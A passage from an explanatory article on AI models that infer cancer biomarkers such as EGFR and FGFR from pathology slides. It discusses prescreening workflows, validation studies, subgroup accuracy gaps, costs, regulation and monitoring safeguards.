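| Replacing the test | Every patient's result | The patient may never get the matching drug | The wrong drug |

Ordering the queue and ruling out are both forms of prescreening, and most of the clinical evidence concerns ruling out. The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) asked 37 experts to agree on minimum standards over four rounds of voting, and Aldea, Salto-Tellez and colleagues report the result in *ESMO basic requirements for AI-based biomarkers in oncology (EBAI)*. The panel expects hospitals to use slide-based predictions of known biomarkers mainly for prescreening. It wants laboratories to confirm every negative prediction unless studies have shown that the model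 is at least as good as the standard test.

That second requirement is stricter than it looks. A rule-out model saves money only because nobody tests the patients it calls negative.

### The EGFR study

Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, found a way to use fewer tests while still sequencing every patient. Their model, EAGLE, predicts EGFR mutations in lung adenocarcinoma. (Neidlinger and colleagues' method of the same name is unrelated.) The team fine-tuned an existing foundation model, Prov-GigaPath, for this task, whereas most developers keep the tile encoder frozen. They trained it on 5,174 slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering. The study used 8,461 slides in total from four institutions, plus 519 from TCGA.

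The AUROC was 0.847 on 1,742 other slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering and 0.870 on 1,484 external images. These images came from only 984 slides, because the researchers scanned most of the Mount Sinai slides on three scanners and counted each scan separately.

| Test group | Images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai, New York (three scanners) | 794 | 0.870–0.884 |
| TCGA | 519 | 0.860 |
| Technical University of Munich | 76 | 0.808 |
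| Sahlgrenska, Gothenburg | 95 | 0.772 |

The two European hospitals had the lowest AUROCs, though they supplied few slides. The type of sample mattered more. At Memorial Sloan Kettering, the AUROC was 0.90 for primary lung tumours and 0.75 for metastases. Campanella and colleagues therefore proposed using EAGLE only on primary tumours.

### How two thresholds save rapid tests

Patients at Memorial Sloan Kettering get two molecular tests. Sequencing covers up to 505 genes but takes a median of 18 days. A rapid PCR-based test for EGFR takes about two days, so doctors can choose a first treatment sooner. The rapid test misses some rarer mutations. Compared with sequencing in 1,685 patients, its sensitivity was 0.918 and its negative predictive value was 0.954. It also uses up tissue, and Mount Sinai's *Study Shows How AI Could Help Pathologists Match Cancer Patients* reports that rapid tests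 leave about one patient in four without enough material for sequencing.

EAGLE gives a score a median of 44 minutes after the molecular laboratory registers the sample. The proposed workflow uses that score in one of three ways:

- Below a low threshold, the laboratory records a provisional negative result and skips the rapid test.
- Above a high threshold, it records a provisional positive result and skips the rapid test.
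- Between the two, it runs the rapid test as usual.

Sequencing goes ahead in every case. The researchers used data from earlier patients to find three pairs of thresholds at which the whole workflow had predictive values about as good as those of the rapid test alone. They then ran a silent trial from May to August 2024, in which the model scored live cases without affecting care. The AUROC was 0.890 on 197 primary tumours.

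| Thresholds | Rapid tests avoided | Negative predictive value | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 and 0.999 | 18% | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| 0.023 and 0.997 | 37% | 0.970 | 0.984 |
| 0.038 and 0.995 | 43% | 0.963 | 0.984 |

The published figures are consistent with a group that had 65 mutated tumours. With the last pair of thresholds, the workflow would have avoided 85 rapid tests, missed five mutations and produced one false positive. The rapid test alone, at its usual sensitivity, would also have missed about five mutations.

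The 43% saving is possible because many tumours have extreme scores, on which the model is usually right, and because the rapid test is also imperfect. The predictive values describe the whole workflow, including the cases that went to the rapid test, and don't measure how often EAGLE's own calls were correct. The trial was also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the negative predictive value at the last pair of thresholds runs from 0.930 to 0.992, so the workflow could be somewhat worse than the rapid test.

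The saving also applies only to primary tumours. The silent trial processed 315 samples, including 118 from metastases. If those 118 still had the rapid test, the laboratory would avoid 27% of its rapid tests.

Because sequencing continues, it should usually reveal a mistake by EAGLE within about three weeks, but the mistake could still affect the first treatment. Campanella and colleagues suggest that hospitals with no rapid test could start chemotherapy or immunotherapy earlier in patients with low scores. This would be riskier than the use they tested, because a patient with a missed mutation could begin the wrong treatment before the sequencing result arrived. A silent trial can't show whether patients would do better, and the researchers call for a trial in which doctors act on the scores.

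### An independent check

Rakaee, Nassar and colleagues (2026) later tested EAGLE on other patients in *Ancestry-Associated Performance Variability of Open-Source AI Models for EGFR Prediction*. They found an AUROC of 0.83 in 1,759 patients at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston and 0.81 in 339 European patients. These results are only slightly below the original ones, which is good evidence that the model works outside the hospitals that developed it.

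A second public model, DeepGEM, did worse, with AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.75. Rakaee and colleagues attribute the difference to EAGLE's adjusted encoder, but the two models were also trained on different patients, so this comparison alone can't establish that the encoder was the cause.

EAGLE was much less accurate in some groups. In Boston, its AUROC was 0.68 in patients of Asian ancestry (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 0.78) and 0.66 in samples from the pleura, the lining around the lungs. It was above 0.80 in most other ancestry groups. EGFR mutations were far more common in the Asian patients, but the gap remained when the researchers compared samples with the same mutation prevalence. Although DeepGEM was trained on Chinese patients, it did no better than chance in the Boston patients of Asian ancestry, with an AUROC of 0.52.

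Rakaee and colleagues also tried the two-threshold workflow, with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.95. It avoided 57% of rapid tests, but its sensitivity was 0.84, compared with about 0.92 in the silent trial. At that sensitivity, it misses about 69 of the 432 mutated tumours in the Boston group. The sensitivity is also lower than the rapid test's at Memorial Sloan Kettering, although Rakaee and colleagues describe it as high.

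### Screening for FGFR alterations in bladder cancer

The pharmaceutical company Johnson & Johnson has let doctors act on a model's predictions. Its drug erdafitinib treats advanced bladder cancers that have certain changes in the FGFR genes. Between 10 and 20% of advanced bladder cancers have these changes, so most patients tested for a trial of the drug are ineligible.

Juan Ramon, Parmar and colleagues (2024), in *Development and deployment of a histopathology-based deep learning algorithm for patient prescreening*, trained a model for the company on about 2,800 slides. The trial team wanted a sensitivity of at least 90% so that the model would miss few eligible patients. In a validation set of 350 patients, the AUROC was 0.75, the sensitivity 88.7% and the specificity 31.8%. The company went ahead although the sensitivity was slightly below the target.

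The researchers used the model in ANNAR, a study that tests tumours for FGFR alterations to find candidates for erdafitinib trials. They first tested it on 188 ANNAR samples and found a sensitivity of 95%. The specificity was 25%, but this figure is very uncertain because only 16% of the samples were negative. The wording of the consent form had excluded most earlier patients without an alteration.

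The model then went live at 89 sites in nine countries. Doctors saw its prediction and had 48 hours to cancel the molecular test. In six weeks the system received 24 samples. It called 17 positive and five negative and could not score the other two. Doctors cancelled one test. All three tumours with a confirmed alteration were among the positive calls, but the 95% confidence interval for a sensitivity of three out of three runs from 29% to 100%. The experiment showed that a trial can fit a model into its daily work across many countries, but it provided almost no information about accuracy or savings.

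ANNAR's larger prospective results are for the laboratory test. According to Johnson & Johnson's *BALVERSA*, a summary of evidence about erdafitinib, the test gave a valid result for 86% of 2,706 patients with metastatic bladder cancer and 66% of 962 with early, non-invasive disease. Only 55% of samples taken from a metastasis gave a valid result. Common reasons for failure included too little RNA and too few tumour cells. Of the patients with valid results, 19% of those with metastatic cancer and 53% of those with early disease had an alteration.

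A larger academic study, *AI allows pre-screening of FGFR3 mutational status using routine histology slides* (Bannier, Saillard and colleagues, 2024), reports more encouraging figures for ruling patients out. It used 1,222 cases to develop and test a model for mutations in FGFR3, the gene most often affected. The model's reported sensitivity was above 93% in advanced and metastatic cancers, with 40% fewer molecular tests on average. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.89 in three validation groups.

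### What it costs to leave 400 patients untested

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with advanced bladder cancer, 150 of whom have an FGFR alteration. The table shows the expected results at each model's published accuracy, compared with choosing the untested patients at random.

| Method | Patients not tested | Altered tumours among them | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juan Ramon and colleagues | 287 | 17 | 94% |
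| Bannier and colleagues | 400 | about 10 | 97% |
| Random choice | 400 | 60 | 85% |

Juan Ramon and colleagues assume that each test costs $5,000. At that price, skipping 400 tests saves $2 million, or about $200,000 for each patient missed. Their own model would save about $84,000 for each patient missed. Neither figure includes the cost of scanning the slides or running the software. Each missed patient may also lose the chance of a targeted drug, while the savings go to others.

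The count of 10 is probably too low for the model by Bannier and colleagues, because it covers only mutations. Patients are also eligible for erdafitinib if part of an FGFR gene has fused with another gene. Markus Eckstein, the study's senior author, writes in a UroToday article of the same title that there were too few fusions to model. In ANNAR, fusions made up 15% of the alterations in metastatic cancer, which would be about 22 of the 150 patients. If the model scores these tumours like unaltered ones, about 10 of the 22 would also go untested, raising the total missed to about 19.

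Eckstein also reports negative predictive values close to 99 or 100% in every validation group, which would require a sensitivity above 93% or a prevalence below 15%. The 2026 review *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* gives a sensitivity of 93.6% and a specificity of 60.2%, which would give a negative predictive value of about 98% at 15% prevalence.

Some of the missed tumours had an FGFR3 mutation but unusually little FGFR3 activity, so the model may be detecting the gene's activity more than the mutation. If such tumours also respond less to erdafitinib, missing them would do less harm than missing tumours that respond well. Comparing treatment results in high-scoring and low-scoring patients with the mutation would show whether they do respond less.

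By the same arithmetic, ruling out MSI looks safer. At its published accuracy and 15% prevalence, MSIntuit, the commercial rule-out test for colorectal cancer, would also leave about 400 of 1,000 patients untested but would miss only three to six with MSI.

### What replacing the test would take

A model that replaces a molecular test must produce few false positives and few false negatives. The ESMO panel requires its error rate to be no worse than the variation between standard molecular assays. For the next year or two, the panel also wants evidence from past patients that the prediction works for its clinical purpose, in addition to agreeing with the laboratory result. Even then, 28.6% of the experts would recommend a confirmatory test before treatment.

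Current accuracy can be far from that standard, as Johnson & Johnson's newer FGFR model, for early bladder cancer, shows. *Inferring FGFR Status from H&E Images Using Digital Pathology*, by Juan Ramon, Koochaki and colleagues, calls the model "an encouraging alternative" to molecular testing. Its AUROCs were 0.80 to 0.86 on three sets totalling 578 slides. In one set, where 41% of tumours had an alteration, its sensitivity was 73% and its specificity 71%. At those rates, about one in five negative results and more than one in three positive results would be wrong.

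The model needs less tissue than PCR testing. A later company poster, *Deep Learning-based Digital Pathology Algorithm Overcomes Tumor Content Limitations* (2025), reports that PCR testing of 169 patients required 410 extra slides, while the model used one slide per patient. The poster emphasises how little AUROC dropped when the researchers included small samples, from 0.90 to 0.87. But sensitivity fell from 93% in samples with at least 100 square millimetres of tumour to 78% when samples as small as one square millimetre were included. The model therefore missed more alterations in patients with small samples, for whom saving tissue matters most.

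Even an accurate prediction that a gene is mutated may not be enough to choose a drug, because some drugs work only against a specific mutation. For example, a KRAS G12C inhibitor suits only tumours with that exact change, so a model that predicts only whether KRAS is mutated can't select patients for it. EAGLE has the same limitation, since different EGFR mutations can require different drugs. Campanella and colleagues therefore require sequencing before a patient starts an EGFR inhibitor.

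### Products and their authorisation

According to Aldea and colleagues, several products already on the market infer a known biomarker from other data, such as routine slides. Their leading example is MSI prescreening in colorectal cancer. In the United States, Tempus sells laboratory tests and also runs models on the slides it receives. The blog Discoveries in Health Policy (2025) reports that before sequencing prostate cancers, Tempus already uses a model to flag those likely to have MSI.

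Tempus's lung cancer test, with its average AUROC of 0.75, could help a laboratory decide which sample to test first. It is not accurate enough to justify giving or withholding a targeted drug.

The lung test is a laboratory-developed test, meaning one laboratory designs and runs it. Aldea and colleagues explain that in the US such tests come under federal rules for clinical laboratories, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is responsible for companion diagnostics. The FDA's *List of Cleared or Approved Companion Diagnostic Devices* defines these as tests that provide information "essential for the safe and effective use" of a particular treatment. A model used on its own to decide who gets erdafitinib would meet this definition, but one used only to move patients up a queue for an approved test would not.

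The same European regulations cover commercial and in-house tests. Aldea and colleagues expect slide models used for screening to fall into risk class C, the second highest for laboratory diagnostics, and those that guide critical treatment decisions to fall into class D, the highest. European data protection law also gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing. Aldea and colleagues conclude that patients must know if a model is replacing the standard test.

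Authorisation does not guarantee that a product has been clinically validated. Aldea and colleagues report that in 2024 more than 40% of FDA-approved AI devices across all of medicine lacked clinical validation data. They argue that a hospital also needs to know how a product performs in its own population and on its own equipment.

Companies also announce "breakthrough" status, which is not an authorisation. The FDA's *Breakthrough Devices Program* offers developers feedback and faster review of later applications. *FDA grants breakthrough device designation to Vesta Bladder Risk Stratify Dx* (Clarke, 2026) reports that the FDA gave this status in May 2026 to a bladder cancer test that works from H&E slides. The test estimates a patient's risk and does not infer a mutation, so its status isn't evidence that regulators accept slides as a substitute for molecular testing.

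### How a shortcut could reach a patient

The Boston results show how using the model to rule out mutations could harm Asian patients, 63% of whom had EGFR mutations, compared with 25% of all patients. If the two-threshold workflow had the same sensitivity (0.84) and specificity (0.99) in both groups, it would miss about 10 mutations among 100 Asian patients. Of its negative results, 22% would be wrong for Asian patients, compared with 5% for the whole group. The true figure for Asian patients is probably higher than 22%, because the model ranked them less accurately.

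Nobody knows whether a shortcut caused the drop. The tumours may look different, or the model may have learned cues that work mainly in patients of European ancestry. The cause makes little difference to a patient whose mutation the model misses. The hospital will still find the mutation a few weeks later if it sequences everyone, but not if it uses the score to decide whom to sequence.

Ruling in a mutation carries the opposite risk, that a patient is treated for a target the tumour doesn't have. Some of EAGLE's false positives in the silent trial had changes in related genes, including ERBB2, MET and ROS1. These tumours may resemble EGFR-mutated ones because their growth signals are similar, but they need different drugs, so a doctor who prescribed an EGFR inhibitor on the score alone would be giving the wrong treatment. The same would happen with a BRAF model that had learned to recognise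 MSI, the kind of confounding that Dawood and colleagues describe.

A model can also get worse after a hospital adopts it. Suppose a new scanner lowers the FGFR model's scores, so that 500 of 1,000 patients go untested instead of 400, and sensitivity falls from 93% to 85%. The number of missed patients would rise from about 10 to about 22. The hospital would not notice these mistakes, because the missed patients never have the laboratory test, and it would save more money because it tests fewer people.

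Testing a random sample of the negative patients would reveal the problem slowly. Among 50 of them, the hospital would expect to find about two altered tumours instead of one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Tracking the share of patients below the threshold would be faster and needs no laboratory results. Among 200 patients, the number below the threshold would rise from about 80 to 100, an increase almost three times the usual random variation. Rescanning a fixed set of old slides before using the new scanner would reveal the problem even sooner.

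Each safeguard catches only some of these failures:

| Failure | Safeguards that catch it | Safeguard that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug after a false positive | Laboratory test before treatment | Tracking the share of positive calls |
| More missed patients in one group | Sensitivity reported by ancestry and sample type | Confirming positive calls |
| Scores that shift with a new scanner | Rescanning old slides; tracking the share below the threshold | The original validation study |
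| A related biomarker used as a cue | Stratified evaluation | External validation |

Confirming positive calls with a laboratory test is the safeguard hospitals are most likely to have, because a targeted drug usually requires a laboratory result anyway. This does not protect patients the model has wrongly ruled out. Sequencing every patient protects both groups, but the model can then reduce only the number of rapid tests, as in the EGFR study.

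The ESMO panel requires continuous automated monitoring after adoption, with alerts when performance drops or the data change. It also requires results to stay consistent across scanners and laboratory protocols. It recommends, but does not require, explanation checks, such as hiding the tumour to see whether accuracy falls, to guard against shortcuts.

Its position on subgroups is less clear. It requires developers to show that a model works across the populations where hospitals will use it, but only recommends checking for bias within a single group of study patients. The drop in performance for Asian patients appeared within one hospital's data. A developer could report good results from several hospitals and never look for such a gap. It would be safer to make subgroup results compulsory for any model that rules patients out.

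### Hospitals with little or no sequencing

All these comparisons assume that the patient would otherwise get a good molecular test, but many patients don't. Campanella and colleagues cite studies in which 24 to 28% of US lung cancer patients had no EGFR test, and note that testing is rarer in many other countries. Rakaee and colleagues cite a survey across 90 countries in which more than 40% of clinicians reported treating patients before biomarker results were available.

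Using the model to decide who gets tested first makes the most sense in these settings. Juan Ramon and colleagues simulated a version of their FGFR model that sorts patients into three groups. At 15% prevalence, the highest-scoring 14% of patients would include nearly half of those with an alteration. A hospital that could pay for only 140 tests per 1,000 patients would find about 69 altered tumours by testing that group, compared with 21 by choosing at random. Patients with low scores would on average be no worse off than under the most extreme shortage, when almost none of them would be tested, but they would be less likely to get a test than under random selection.

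The case for relying on the prediction is much weaker if no laboratory test follows. About half of the patients in the highest-scoring group have no FGFR alteration, so treating all of them would give many an expensive drug with side effects and no target. The hospital would also need a scanner and local patients with known results to check the thresholds. For EGFR, the Boston results are a particular reason not to assume that a model developed in New York will work in Asia, where these mutations are common.

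The strongest objection to using slide models is that the money could instead make direct tests cheaper and easier to get. A direct test can identify the exact alteration, which a doctor needs to know to choose a drug, and it works whether or not the alteration changes how the tissue looks. This objection is persuasive where a hospital can afford to test everyone, but a slide model that costs little per patient may help other hospitals use the tests they have. Any cost comparison should include the price of scanning.

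Direct tests are also becoming possible without tumour tissue. *Prospective multicenter study of ctDNA versus tumor tissue guiding FGFR targeted therapy* examined tumour DNA in the blood of 208 patients with metastatic bladder cancer. Among 125 patients with detectable tumour DNA and a tissue result, the two tests agreed in 90%. The blood test found 84% of the alterations found by the tissue test, and identified seven further cases. It is no more sensitive than the FGFR slide models, but a positive result shows which alteration the patient has. A blood test would therefore be the better next step for a patient whose tissue test has failed. If the blood contained too little tumour DNA, a high slide score could help the doctor and patient decide whether another biopsy was worth the risk.
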